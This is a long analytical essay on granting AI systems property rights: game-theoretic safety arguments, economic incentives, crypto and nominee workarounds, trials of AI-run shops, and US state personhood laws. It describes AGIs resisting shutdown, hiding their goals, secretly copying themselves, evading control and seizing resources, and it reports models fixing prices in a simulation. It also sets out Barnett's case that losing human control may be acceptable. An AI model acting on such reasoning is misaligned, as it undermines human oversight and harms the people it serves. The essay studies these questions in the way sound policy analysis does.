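In the total of 5,001, a trade ten years from now has the same weight as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 adds up to only 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is worth more however many rounds there are.

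The two sides prefer peaceful trade to conflict only if they discount the future by less than 0.06 per cent a round. That limit is about 20 per cent a year if they trade daily, but about 0.7 per cent a year if they trade monthly.

The risk that trade will end reduces the value of future trade, just as impatience does. If the AGI sees a 1-in-1,000 chance in each round that trade will end for good, it should value all its future trade at about 3,000. Frequent and valuable trades would therefore make peace more secure, while a legislature that kept threatening to repeal the rights would make it less secure.

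The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how rich trade has made both sides. An attacker's total payoff is the same whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned before. A real AGI that had traded for ten years could keep its savings and seize a much richer economy. It would compare that prize with the value of future trade, and past trades would not affect the choice. The argument can still hold after this correction, but only if future trade stays valuable enough, which depends on people keeping a comparative advantage in something the AGI wants.

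Even when trade is better for both sides, they may still fight, because an AGI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other's help. If long-run trade is worth 10,000 to the AGI, it should trade unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 83 per cent. If trade is worth only 5,500, it should fight once that chance is above 33 per cent. Legal rights could help by showing the AGI that people intend to trade.

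### Whether courts would bind both sides

The contracts also need courts that will rule for an AGI and officials who will enforce those rulings. Some scholars of international relations think law has little effect on conflicts between great powers because no higher authority can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein reply that the people who decide what happens to an AGI are subject to enforceable law. A judge will not enforce an AGI's contract just because she understands the game theory, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model a bank account unless the law requires it.

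This is a good reason to think that changing the law would change how people behave. It is a weaker reason to think the AGI would behave differently, because the AGI would have to expect the courts to remain fair and the police to remain able to act against it. The AGI would have less reason to expect the police to remain able to do so if AI systems took over much of the work of the police and the courts.

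### When there are many AGIs

Salib and Goldstein treat all AGIs as a single player. They argue that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate, and that the first AGI might discourage investment in others.

If a thousand AGIs with different goals appeared instead, any one of them could start a catastrophe. If each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 per cent. The other AGIs would lose valuable trade if the attack succeeded, so they might help people stop it. But they might join the attack if they thought they could divide people's property among themselves.

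People also act separately and have different incentives. A company that switches off its AGI gets all the savings, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so it might attack even when peace would be better for people as a whole. One possible remedy is to give the company a share of what its AGI earns, because it would then lose income if it deleted a productive system. Windfall Trust's essay suggests such a share as a way to keep AI companies investing.

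### When the AGI grows stronger

Salib and Goldstein also compare war with a peaceful division of resources. If war destroys a fifth of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. The table extends their example to a stronger AGI.

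| AGI's chance of winning | AGI's expected share from war | People's expected share from war | Most that people could keep in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 28% |

A peaceful deal is possible in every row, but the terms get worse for people as the AGI's chance of winning rises. If people expect that chance to rise from 50 to 90 per cent, they have a reason to attack now, because war now would give them 40 per cent of today's resources on average, while a peaceful deal later would leave them with at most 28 per cent.

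Salib and Goldstein answer that trade avoids this trap because it increases total resources. For this to work in this example, the total would have to grow by more than 43 per cent if people later got the best possible deal, and more than fivefold if they got the worst. Growth on that scale is possible over several decades, but people would have to trust that it would happen.

An AGI would need to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to trade with people. It would have to be able to defeat them while losing almost nothing, before they could even destroy the resources it wanted, or have no work worth giving them. Salib and Goldstein think the rights would increase the danger only if they let a moderately powerful AGI reach that point. Otherwise the rights would help or make no difference, because in their model an AGI without rights is almost certain to fight.

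The conclusion depends largely on that last assumption. Suppose people would lose half of all fights with a moderately powerful AGI, and that an AGI with rights has a 30 per cent chance of becoming unbeatable and then attacking. If a fight is certain without the rights, granting them lowers the risk of defeat from 50 to 30 per cent. But if technical controls make a fight only 20 per cent likely, the risk without the rights is 10 per cent, and granting them raises it to 30 per cent.

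#### Duties and defences

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AGI's rights so that it does not become unbeatable. It could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, and lawmakers might also stop it from getting better at tasks that people still do best. It might have to record how it uses computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Salib and Goldstein also mention bans on buying weapons and running influence campaigns in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024). They argue that such bans can work only once the AGI has property to lose.

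Ordinary damages would be too small, because buying a weapon does no harm until someone uses it. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how far the violation helped the AGI escape control. They would also deny AGIs a right to copy themselves freely and a general right to privacy. An AGI with money could still rent computers through a chain of companies and run secret copies on them, so enforcing these limits would require close inspection of data centres as well as a good statute.

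People could also strengthen their position by building an off-switch. Even one that worked only some of the time would make it risky for an AGI to attack people. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AGI far more than it would hurt people. The system would need safeguards against accidents and false alarms.

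### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AGIs became moderately powerful, and perhaps as soon as AI systems could use them for their own benefit. Today's AI systems, like children, sometimes agree to foolish deals. One company's chatbot reportedly gave a customer an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

Granting these rights early could also build trust. People can still take everything a weak AI system produces, so if they share the gains with it, they give up something they could have kept. A stronger AGI could later treat that sacrifice as evidence that people meant to cooperate.

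One worry is that early rights would be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override those rights if AI systems did something frightening, such as trying to seize power. That is plausible after a failed attack, but less so if AI systems slowly buy land and companies, because no single event would then persuade everyone to act.

Their reply also weakens the promise. If people can easily cancel the rights after a scare, an AGI has to allow for losing them because of a false alarm or another AGI's crime. Making the rights harder to cancel would also make an early mistake harder to correct. A law that allowed withdrawal only after a court found a serious violation by that AGI would reduce this conflict, but people might not have time to wait for the court.

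### Whether AGIs would produce more if they kept their earnings

Windfall Trust's essay *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for these rights, arguing that AGIs would work harder and invent more if they kept their earnings. An AGI's owner might even block useful inventions, as slaveholders in the American South opposed machines that would have reduced the demand for slave labour.

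The owner might also put the AGI in the wrong job. OpenAI would probably not let its best model do research for Anthropic, even if the model would be most useful there. An unpaid AGI also has no wages to compare between jobs, so a system with exceptional scientific talent could end up answering customer complaints.

The evidence comes from people who worked under different economic systems. One study the essay cites found that energy workers in East Germany's planned economy were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. But the two countries also differed in equipment, management and access to trade, so the gap does not measure the effect of workers' incentives alone.

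An AGI's owner can also see what customers will pay, and can rent the system to the highest bidder. This would correct most of the misallocation without letting the AGI own anything. The owner would still have a reason to keep the AGI from competitors, though a government could address that through competition law.

The essay argues that owners could not simply force AGIs to work well. It claims that watching and punishing an AGI would be harder and more expensive than watching and punishing a person, and that an owner could not force it to reveal which job suits it best. This may be right if AGIs become good at hiding what they can do. But the repeated testing that could check an AI manager's honesty might also reveal some hidden abilities.

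An AGI that shared its owner's goals would work hard without pay. The argument that paying AGIs would make them more productive is therefore strongest for an AGI that has its own goals and can hide how hard it is trying. That kind of AGI would also be the most dangerous if it had a large fortune.

### Legal freedom as insurance

Matthew Barnett, the researcher who warned that AGI could push wages below subsistence, supports some legal freedom for AI systems as a precaution. He expects AI systems with their own goals to appear before any system could overpower people. If such a system would be shut down as soon as it revealed its goals, it would have a reason to hide them or copy itself to another computer. It would have less reason to deceive anyone if the law let it earn money and pursue its goals openly.

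His example is an AI system whose goal is to collect as many paper clips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human-level, theft or fraud would put it at risk of being shut down, and it could then collect no more. With a bank account, it could work for money and buy paper clips.

Barnett would combine this freedom with technical controls. He also thinks people would lose little by granting it if alignment turned out to be easy, because an aligned AI system could give its income to the people whose goals it shared. But people might not know whether a system was aligned. A misaligned AI system could donate its income for several years to win their trust, then stop once it was harder to control.

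One critic objected that property would not satisfy the paper-clip system. Owning property would get it more paper clips, but it might get even more by also secretly starting a pandemic that hurt its competitors. Whatever limits lawmakers set, some AI systems would gain by breaking them. Barnett replied that people with very different goals mostly live in peace because the law makes cooperation more rewarding than crime. He argued that lawmakers could do the same for most AI systems, and that few would want to steal or do harm for its own sake.

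The critic answered that most people do not look for profitable crimes, because they care about fitting in, and that honest police officers and judges can deal with the few who do. In a society of purely strategic AI systems, the officials might take bribes whenever they would gain from it. Barnett thinks this underestimates the influence of culture. People adopted contract law and banks because they worked, not by instinct, and then came to respect them. He expects rational AI systems to do the same.

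Barnett's reply explains why an AI system would obey rules that served its goals, but not why it would keep obeying them once it had found a safe way to cheat. Developers could try to train the system to dislike cheating, but the better this worked, the less they would need property rights to keep the system peaceful.

### The trade that keeps the peace also enriches the AI

The safety argument conflicts with the worry about machine-owned wealth. In this argument, an AGI stays peaceful because it expects to gain from trade, and those gains make it richer. In Salib and Goldstein's model, both sides earn 3 in every round, so their wealth stays equal. But if people spend most of their earnings and the AGI reinvests its own, the AGI's share of wealth grows. Greater wealth could then improve its chance of winning a war, which could let it demand a larger share for staying peaceful.

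A government could tax the AGI, but this would give the AGI less reason to keep the peace. If a tax took a third of its earnings, each trade would be worth 2 to it instead of 3, and it would need 2,501 rounds instead of 1,667 to earn more from trade than from an attack. Spending the revenue on people would increase their gain from peace but would not replace what the AGI had lost. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that trade becomes pointless, since the governments would lose the benefits too. This suggests that moderate taxes could work, though they might not be high enough to stop the AGI's share from growing.

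The conflict would be milder if AGIs earned very little. A reader of Barnett's work objected that they probably would, because competition from new copies would hold their pay down to their running costs. They would then accumulate hardly any wealth, but would also have little to lose by fighting. Barnett expects AI workers to earn more than their running costs while they are still scarce, and perhaps for longer if regulations make new ones expensive to create. Limits on copying, which Salib and Goldstein want for safety, could therefore raise AGIs' pay and speed up the transfer of wealth.

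A legislature cannot get the full safety benefit and also keep AGIs poor. It would have to weigh the risk of violent conflict, which could arise as soon as an AGI can resist shutdown, against a loss of economic control that might take decades. The rights look much better to someone who thinks conflict is likely without them than to someone who expects technical controls to work.

### Whether losing control would itself be a harm

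Barnett questions whether a gradual loss of human control would be bad. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems kill people or take what they own, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people keep their safety and legal rights but hold a shrinking share of wealth and power. In the peaceful case, most people might live better than they do now, just as many aristocrats stayed rich after industrialists overtook them.

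Barnett's moral argument is that having a mind made of silicon is no reason to have fewer freedoms. Parents let their children grow up, form their own goals and sometimes become powerful, and he sees no good reason to deny the same freedom to an AI system with similar mental abilities. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who must serve their parents for life, and who may have their minds rewritten by those parents if they develop wishes of their own. Most people would find this horrifying, yet he thinks it closely resembles what many researchers mean by aligning an AI system.

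Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, so an AGI's preferences count even if no human shares them. He also expects advanced AI systems to have complex goals and probably some form of consciousness, so a future they controlled would not have to be empty or dull. That is a guess about minds that do not yet exist, and someone who thinks such systems will feel nothing has much less reason to accept his conclusion.

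His comparison with children also leaves out the decision to create the AI systems. People could owe an existing AGI some freedom without having a duty to build it or to let it acquire most of the world's resources. Parents also usually have a few children, not a million at once, and those children depend on other people as much as everyone else does.

People may also value governing themselves, even if someone else could make them richer. A retired person with a generous income but no influence over the law has lost self-government, which money does not replace. She has also lost some protection, because her income and legal rights now depend on others' decisions. Barnett does not count the change as peaceful if AI systems take over politics so completely that people lose all their rights. But if AI systems held most of the wealth and power, people could do little to stop them from later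 removing those rights.

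## Whether the same harm would come without the rights

Much of the harm that critics expect from AI systems owning property could also happen in an economy where every machine belongs to a person. The web designer who worked for Ana loses his job to an AI system whether she owns the system or it owns itself. Comparing economies with the same machines but different owners shows the effect of the legal rights themselves.

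### Three ways to own the same machines

Consider a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults that produces $100 million a year. AI systems do most of the work, so wages total only $10 million, or $10,000 per adult. The owners of the AI systems and other capital receive the remaining $90 million.

If ten people own all the capital, each of them gets about $9 million a year and the other 990 live on $10,000. If everyone owns an equal share, everyone gets $100,000. If AI systems own all the capital, all 1,000 people live on $10,000.

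Before taxes, then, 990 of the 1,000 people earn the same whether the other ten own the machines or the machines own themselves, except for whatever the 990 earn from the ten owners' spending.

Most people could also lose political influence even if AI systems had no rights. If ten people own the machines that do the work and pay nearly all the taxes, the government has little reason to please anyone else. That would meet most of the conditions for gradual disempowerment. But human owners have weaknesses that an AI owner may lack. They can go to prison, they grow old, and they need the same food and air as everyone else.

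Wages still fall under wide ownership, but dividends replace them. The government also still depends on ordinary citizens for its revenue, though no longer for their work. But wide ownership is hard to maintain. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to managers and wealthy investors. Alaska's oil fund avoids this problem by paying residents a yearly dividend without giving them shares they could sell.

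| Harm | A few people own the AI systems | Everyone owns a share | AI systems own themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages fall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People without other capital become poor | Yes, unless the state taxes the owners | No, while they keep their shares | Yes, unless the state taxes the AI owners |
| The government stops needing most people's taxes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People as a group own a shrinking share of wealth | No | No | Yes, if AI owners save more |

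Only the harm in the last row requires AI systems to own anything. But the right to own property could also turn the second economy into the third, because AI systems could buy shares from people who needed cash. Without that right, only people or companies could buy the shares, though ownership could still end up with ten of them.

### Wallets, nominees and owners who always agree

Refusing AI systems property rights might not keep assets out of their control. The simplest way around a refusal is a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret number, can sign payments on a public ledger. The network checks the signature but not the signer's identity, so software can pay as easily as a person. A developer can seal the key inside a protected part of a processor where nobody can read it. The AI system could then collect fees and rent servers from companies that accept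 the currency.

This gives the system control without ownership, so it could not sue a hacker who stole the key. The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way. Most wealth also cannot be held in a crypto wallet. Land registries and share registers record the names of legal persons, so an AI system would need a person or company to hold farmland for it.

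Such a person is a nominee, someone who holds an asset in her own name for somebody else's benefit. Ordinarily, the beneficiary can sue a nominee who keeps the asset. An AI system cannot sue, so if Ana held $1 million for one, the money would legally be hers. She would owe the tax on it, her creditors could claim it, and her children would inherit it.

The system could reduce the risk with a wallet that needs two keys, one held by Ana and one by the system, but this would not work for land. Ana might also want to be paid. If nominees charged 5 per cent of the assets each year, the wealth of an AI system that earned 10 per cent would grow at only 5 per cent. If human wealth grew at 4 per cent, AI-controlled wealth would then take 480 years to go from 1 per cent of the total to half, compared with 82 years without the fee.

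A company with a compliant owner is the most effective of these workarounds because it is entirely legal. Under Delaware's proposal (Fortune, 2026), Ana could be the sole member of an AI-run company and approve everything its AI agent suggested, including reinvesting all profits. Her $1 million business would then grow to about $117 million in fifty years, as it would under an AI owner.

But Ana could change her mind at any time and take the money out, and so could her heirs. The arrangement therefore lasts only if each owner leaves the money in, even though taking it out would make them rich. That may be common for a few years, when the business is small or the owner is not paying attention, but it seems much less likely over several generations.

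### Who holds Truth Terminal's money

The chatbot Truth Terminal is a real example of these arrangements. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he used an openly available Llama model and let the bot post on X with limited autonomy. Its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token called Goatseus Maximus, which led some people to call the bot the first AI millionaire.

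The bot did not own the tokens and apparently could not spend them. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, it could only produce text and memes, and could not create tokens or trade. The same page quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a review found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet and the bot's intellectual property.

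In early 2025 Ayrey's team set up a non-profit foundation called the Truth Collective. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, it is meant to manage the bot's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AI systems can own property and pay taxes. CryptoRank reports that the foundation can also hire staff and buy processors. A sale of another joke token, Fartcoin, suggests that people still made the important decisions. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the tokens privately on condition that the buyer held them responsibly.

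Truth Terminal is therefore poor evidence that an AI system can already own a fortune, but better evidence that people will volunteer to hold one for it. Ayrey asks the bot about its desires and works to carry them out, according to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). A nominee who believes in the cause may charge nothing, which would remove a yearly fee that would otherwise slow the growth of AI-controlled wealth. The bot also attracted its money through fame, without running a business or having any legal rights.

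### How AI agents have done with real businesses

To keep accumulating wealth, an AI system would normally have to earn profits. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, began studying whether one could, using a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. For about a month, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

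Claudius lost money, and its largest loss came from metal cubes, a joke product that it bought in bulk and sold below cost. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address.

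The second phase used newer models, gave Claudius better records of customers and costs, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses had largely disappeared by December. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

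The agents also had trouble following the law. They were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A person had to approve every purchase, and staff had to rescue the agents from bad deals. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

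By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs a fee for help with ordering and restocking.

#### Results in simulation

AI agents do better in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version simulates a year of business with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final balance across five runs.

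In a competitive version of the vending simulation reported in August 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also coordinated their prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. Real competitors who agree on a minimum price can go to prison in the United States, even if one breaks the agreement. Models could fix prices for human owners just as easily as for themselves, so refusing AI systems property rights would not prevent price-fixing.

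#### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop, Andon Market, managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and names Luna as "Owner", but legally Luna cannot own a shop, and Andon Labs is the tenant.

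After five months, about $60,000 remained, and the shop had taken in about $20,000. The AI cost another $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, but that figure may be the remaining balance.

Even the smaller loss probably leaves out some costs. If Luna started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent $60,000. Rent and AI costs alone would come to $57,500, leaving $2,500 for five months of stock and wages. Andon Labs must have paid some bills from other funds.

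Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a public channel. Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. An SFGate reporter who visited the shop wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. Both accounts could be true if those people rarely refuse anything.

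#### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, managed by an AI agent called Mona. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity, permits for outdoor seating and accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at one time. In about a month, Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 of goods.

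Andon Labs later switched Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, but the café was still unprofitable in November. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona had stopped ordering fresh food in the summer because pastries were going to waste. Lunch customers found empty display cases and left. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

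### What a few months can show about fifty years

The trials show that an AI agent can already find suppliers, hire staff and handle money, but that its mistakes can easily cost more than it earns. Without Andon Labs, both the shop and the café would probably have closed. The trials are good evidence that giving property rights to the AI agents of 2026 would not immediately make them rich.

Cheaper AI would not have saved the San Francisco shop. Epoch AI found that the cost of AI on benchmarks had been falling 13-fold each year. A fall that large would have cut Luna's AI bill from $20,000 to about $1,500. But the shop took in about $4,000 a month, little more than half its rent. Luna would have needed to sell much more, or choose a business that did not need a shop.

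Better models might do both. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within about half a year, although some of the improvement came from new tools and from employees who got tired of asking for discounts. A shop and a café are also hard tests, because running them takes good judgement about local customers and physical goods. An AI agent might do better selling software, which it can deliver itself.

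AI owners could accumulate wealth in the long run even if nearly all of them failed. Suppose a thousand AI owners start with equal amounts and 950 of them immediately lose everything. If the other fifty earn 10 per cent a year while human wealth grows at 4 per cent, the survivors will regain the whole group's original share of wealth in about 53 years. Trials of a few agents can reveal typical mistakes, but little about the rare successes that would matter most over several decades.

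The trials also did not test how an AI system behaves when it has its own money. Luna and Mona could not keep a profit, and nobody could sue them for a loss. Their kindness to staff and customers may not last in a competitive market. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests.

More evidence may come from businesses outside Andon Labs. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that would let anyone hand a business over to AI agents. The agents would have access to email, phones and banking without any new legal rights.

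### What a formal right would add

An AI system with a wallet, a nominee or a compliant owner still lacks some advantages that a legal owner has. How much those advantages matter depends on the harm.

Court enforcement matters most for large, slow projects. Without it, an AI system can ask for payment in advance or use a program that releases the money on delivery. These methods work well enough for a website but not for a power station, where the builder must spend money for years before the buyer receives anything. A company with a human member can already sign contracts for such projects, so a formal right would add little to what an AI system could accumulate if it had a human owner willing to do as it asks.

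The safety argument for AI rights depends much more on court enforcement than the economic harm does. Salib and Goldstein expect an AGI to stay peaceful because courts will protect what it earns. An AI that relies on a nominee's goodwill has no such protection. If a government refused the rights but tolerated workarounds such as nominees, AI systems could gain resources while still expecting people to take everything away. That might bring some of the economic harm with little of the safety benefit.

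Bank accounts and credit could help AI systems accumulate wealth faster. American banks must verify their customers' identities, and an AI system cannot provide identification for itself. Blockchain lending programs don't check identity, but they usually require collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose an AI owner earns 10 per cent a year on its investments and a bank lends it as much as it already owns at 5 per cent interest. Its own wealth then grows by 15 per cent a year. If human wealth grows at 4 per cent, AI owners would go from 1 per cent of all wealth to half in about 46 years, instead of 82 without borrowing. People can also borrow to invest, which would reduce this advantage.

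Protection from theft and seizure may matter more than credit. Suppose an AI system that holds its money informally has a 5.5 per cent chance each year of losing everything, because a hacker might steal the key or a nominee might keep the money. On average its wealth then grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 10, no faster than human wealth. An enforceable right of ownership could remove much of that risk. The government would also have to compensate the AI system for taking its property.

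Informal control also makes it harder for victims to collect damages. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic address could identify an AI system even when it has no known owner. A court could name the system in a judgment and perhaps trace its payments, but it would still need the key to take bitcoin from the system's wallet. Collecting from a formal owner with a bank account and registered land would be much easier.

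A formal right would also let the AI system's wealth survive its founder. Money that Ana holds as a nominee passes to her heirs when she dies, and they may want to spend it. A trust could avoid this problem without giving the AI system any rights. A human or corporate trustee would own the money and use it to keep the AI system running. Delaware lets a trust with a purpose but no human beneficiary last forever, while many other states stop enforcing such trusts after 21 years. The arrangement would still need trustees who follow the instructions.

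### How much depends on the grant

Whether giving AI systems these rights is decisive depends on the harm. The rights are secondary for wages, because the price of computing power limits what people can earn no matter who owns the computers. They are also secondary for most people's political influence, because a government that lives on taxes from a few rich owners can ignore everyone else, whether or not those owners are human. And a right to keep profits is worth little to an AI system until it can run a business well enough to make them.

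Granting the rights matters far more to whether people as a group keep the world's wealth. Without them, an AI system has to rely on informal arrangements, which lose money to theft, fees and heirs. Even moderate losses could cancel the growth advantage of an AI that never spends. Each fortune also needs a cooperative human, although one nominee or trustee could serve many AI systems. A legal right removes that need and gives the AI system access to land, shares and credit.

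Giving AI systems these rights also makes the shift in economic control harder to reverse. If a human member has approved every decision of an AI-run company for thirty years, the company's wealth is still legally hers, and she or her heirs can take it back in a day. No person would have that power if an AI owned the company.

Granting the rights would matter less if AI systems could take what they wanted by force, since they would not need a court's permission. It would also matter less if many people were willing to do as Ayrey has and hold money for an AI system without spending it themselves. Neither seems to be the case today, so refusing the rights would probably still considerably slow AI systems' accumulation of wealth. Refusing them would not help the 990 people in the first economy, who need a share of the capital or of the taxes on it.

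## Laws and proposals that forbid or limit the rights

Four American states have passed laws that exclude AI systems from legal personhood. None of these laws mentions companies run by AI, a legal form that Delaware and Argentina want to create. Bills in Missouri and Ohio would deny AI systems personhood and also stop them from owning property or managing a company. Other proposals would allow AI systems some economic rights, with conditions.

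### What the four state laws forbid

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024, forbids any "governmental entity" to grant legal personhood to AI or recognize AI as a legal person. The ban applies to courts, the legislature, local councils and any agency that makes rules or decides cases. Legal personhood means the rights and obligations of an individual, or those of a person "other than an individual", such as a company. A Utah judge therefore cannot treat an AI system as a legal person in the way a company is, even for a single lawsuit. Because the ban covers obligations as well as rights, the judge also cannot order the system itself to pay damages.

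The ban also covers the legislature itself, but a later legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute, so the law mainly restrains courts and agencies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported in June that the case was pending.

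Idaho passed the first of these laws. According to LegiScan's *ID H0720*, the governor signed it on 31 March 2022 and it took effect that July. Under the law, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The law also preserves the status of any corporation or other entity that the state recognized before 1 July 2022, according to the text reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*.

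Because of that date, someone suing a company with an AI manager and a newly invented legal form might argue that the clause protects only older kinds of company. The better reading is that a company remains a company whoever manages it, since the clause only lists what the ban does not affect. But the doubt is serious enough that Linda Halsey, a legal scholar cited in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026), wants Idaho to repeal the ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI.

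North Dakota and Tennessee only changed a definition. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) excludes AI from the state code's definition of "person." The original bill would have prohibited AI personhood outright, and Liebman notes that it would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies.

Tennessee's law dates from April 2026. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. An earlier version, described in Legilist's *SB 837*, would also have defined "life" and "natural person". The sponsors had complained that companies were appointing AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The definition that passed does not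 directly address who may run a company.

Defining "person" to exclude AI systems is weaker than banning AI personhood. In Tennessee, an AI system cannot apply for a licence that the code makes available to any "person", but legislators could define the word differently in a new statute on AI companies without repealing anything. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts all four laws as bans on AI personhood, whereas Liebman puts Idaho and Utah in a separate group from North Dakota. His grouping fits the laws' wording better, and Tennessee belongs with North Dakota.

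All four laws would prevent an AI system from owning Ana's website business directly, but her LLC could own it and follow the system's every decision, because the LLC is still a legal person. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the laws leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation.

### Bills that also cover property and management

Several legislatures copied Utah's approach. The Missouri House of Representatives' 2025 bill, *HB 721*, used Utah's list of excluded things, which includes AI, weather and plants, but did not address property or management. Washington and South Carolina considered the same list. Washington's bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights, so AI was not its sponsor's main concern.

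Missouri's 2026 bills were more specific. Legilist's *SB 1474* describes a bill that would bar AI systems from holding title to property or serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. The bill would attribute any assets associated with an AI system to people or organizations. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that a similar bill from Senator Mike Moon would make the owner or user responsible for any harm.

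Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The bill would also ban marriage to AI systems, and this provision attracted the most attention. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, worried that an AI spouse could hold power of attorney and make someone's financial and medical decisions.

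| | Can an AI system be a legal person? | Can it own property itself? | Can it manage a company? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Utah | No | No | Not addressed | In force |
| North Dakota and Tennessee | Not a "person" in the state code | Probably not | Not addressed | In force |
| Missouri, SB 1474 | No | No | No | Did not pass in 2026 |
| Ohio, HB 469 | No | No | No | Pending in June 2026 |

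The Missouri bill's rule on attributing assets may be more useful than its ban on ownership by AI systems. If an AI system controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, the rule would supply a legal owner whom victims could sue and the state could tax. That owner could be an organization rather than a human, because the bill allows either.

Ohio's rule on bank accounts limits control as well as ownership. Depending on how courts read "manage", it could stop Ana from letting software pay her suppliers, as many businesses already do.

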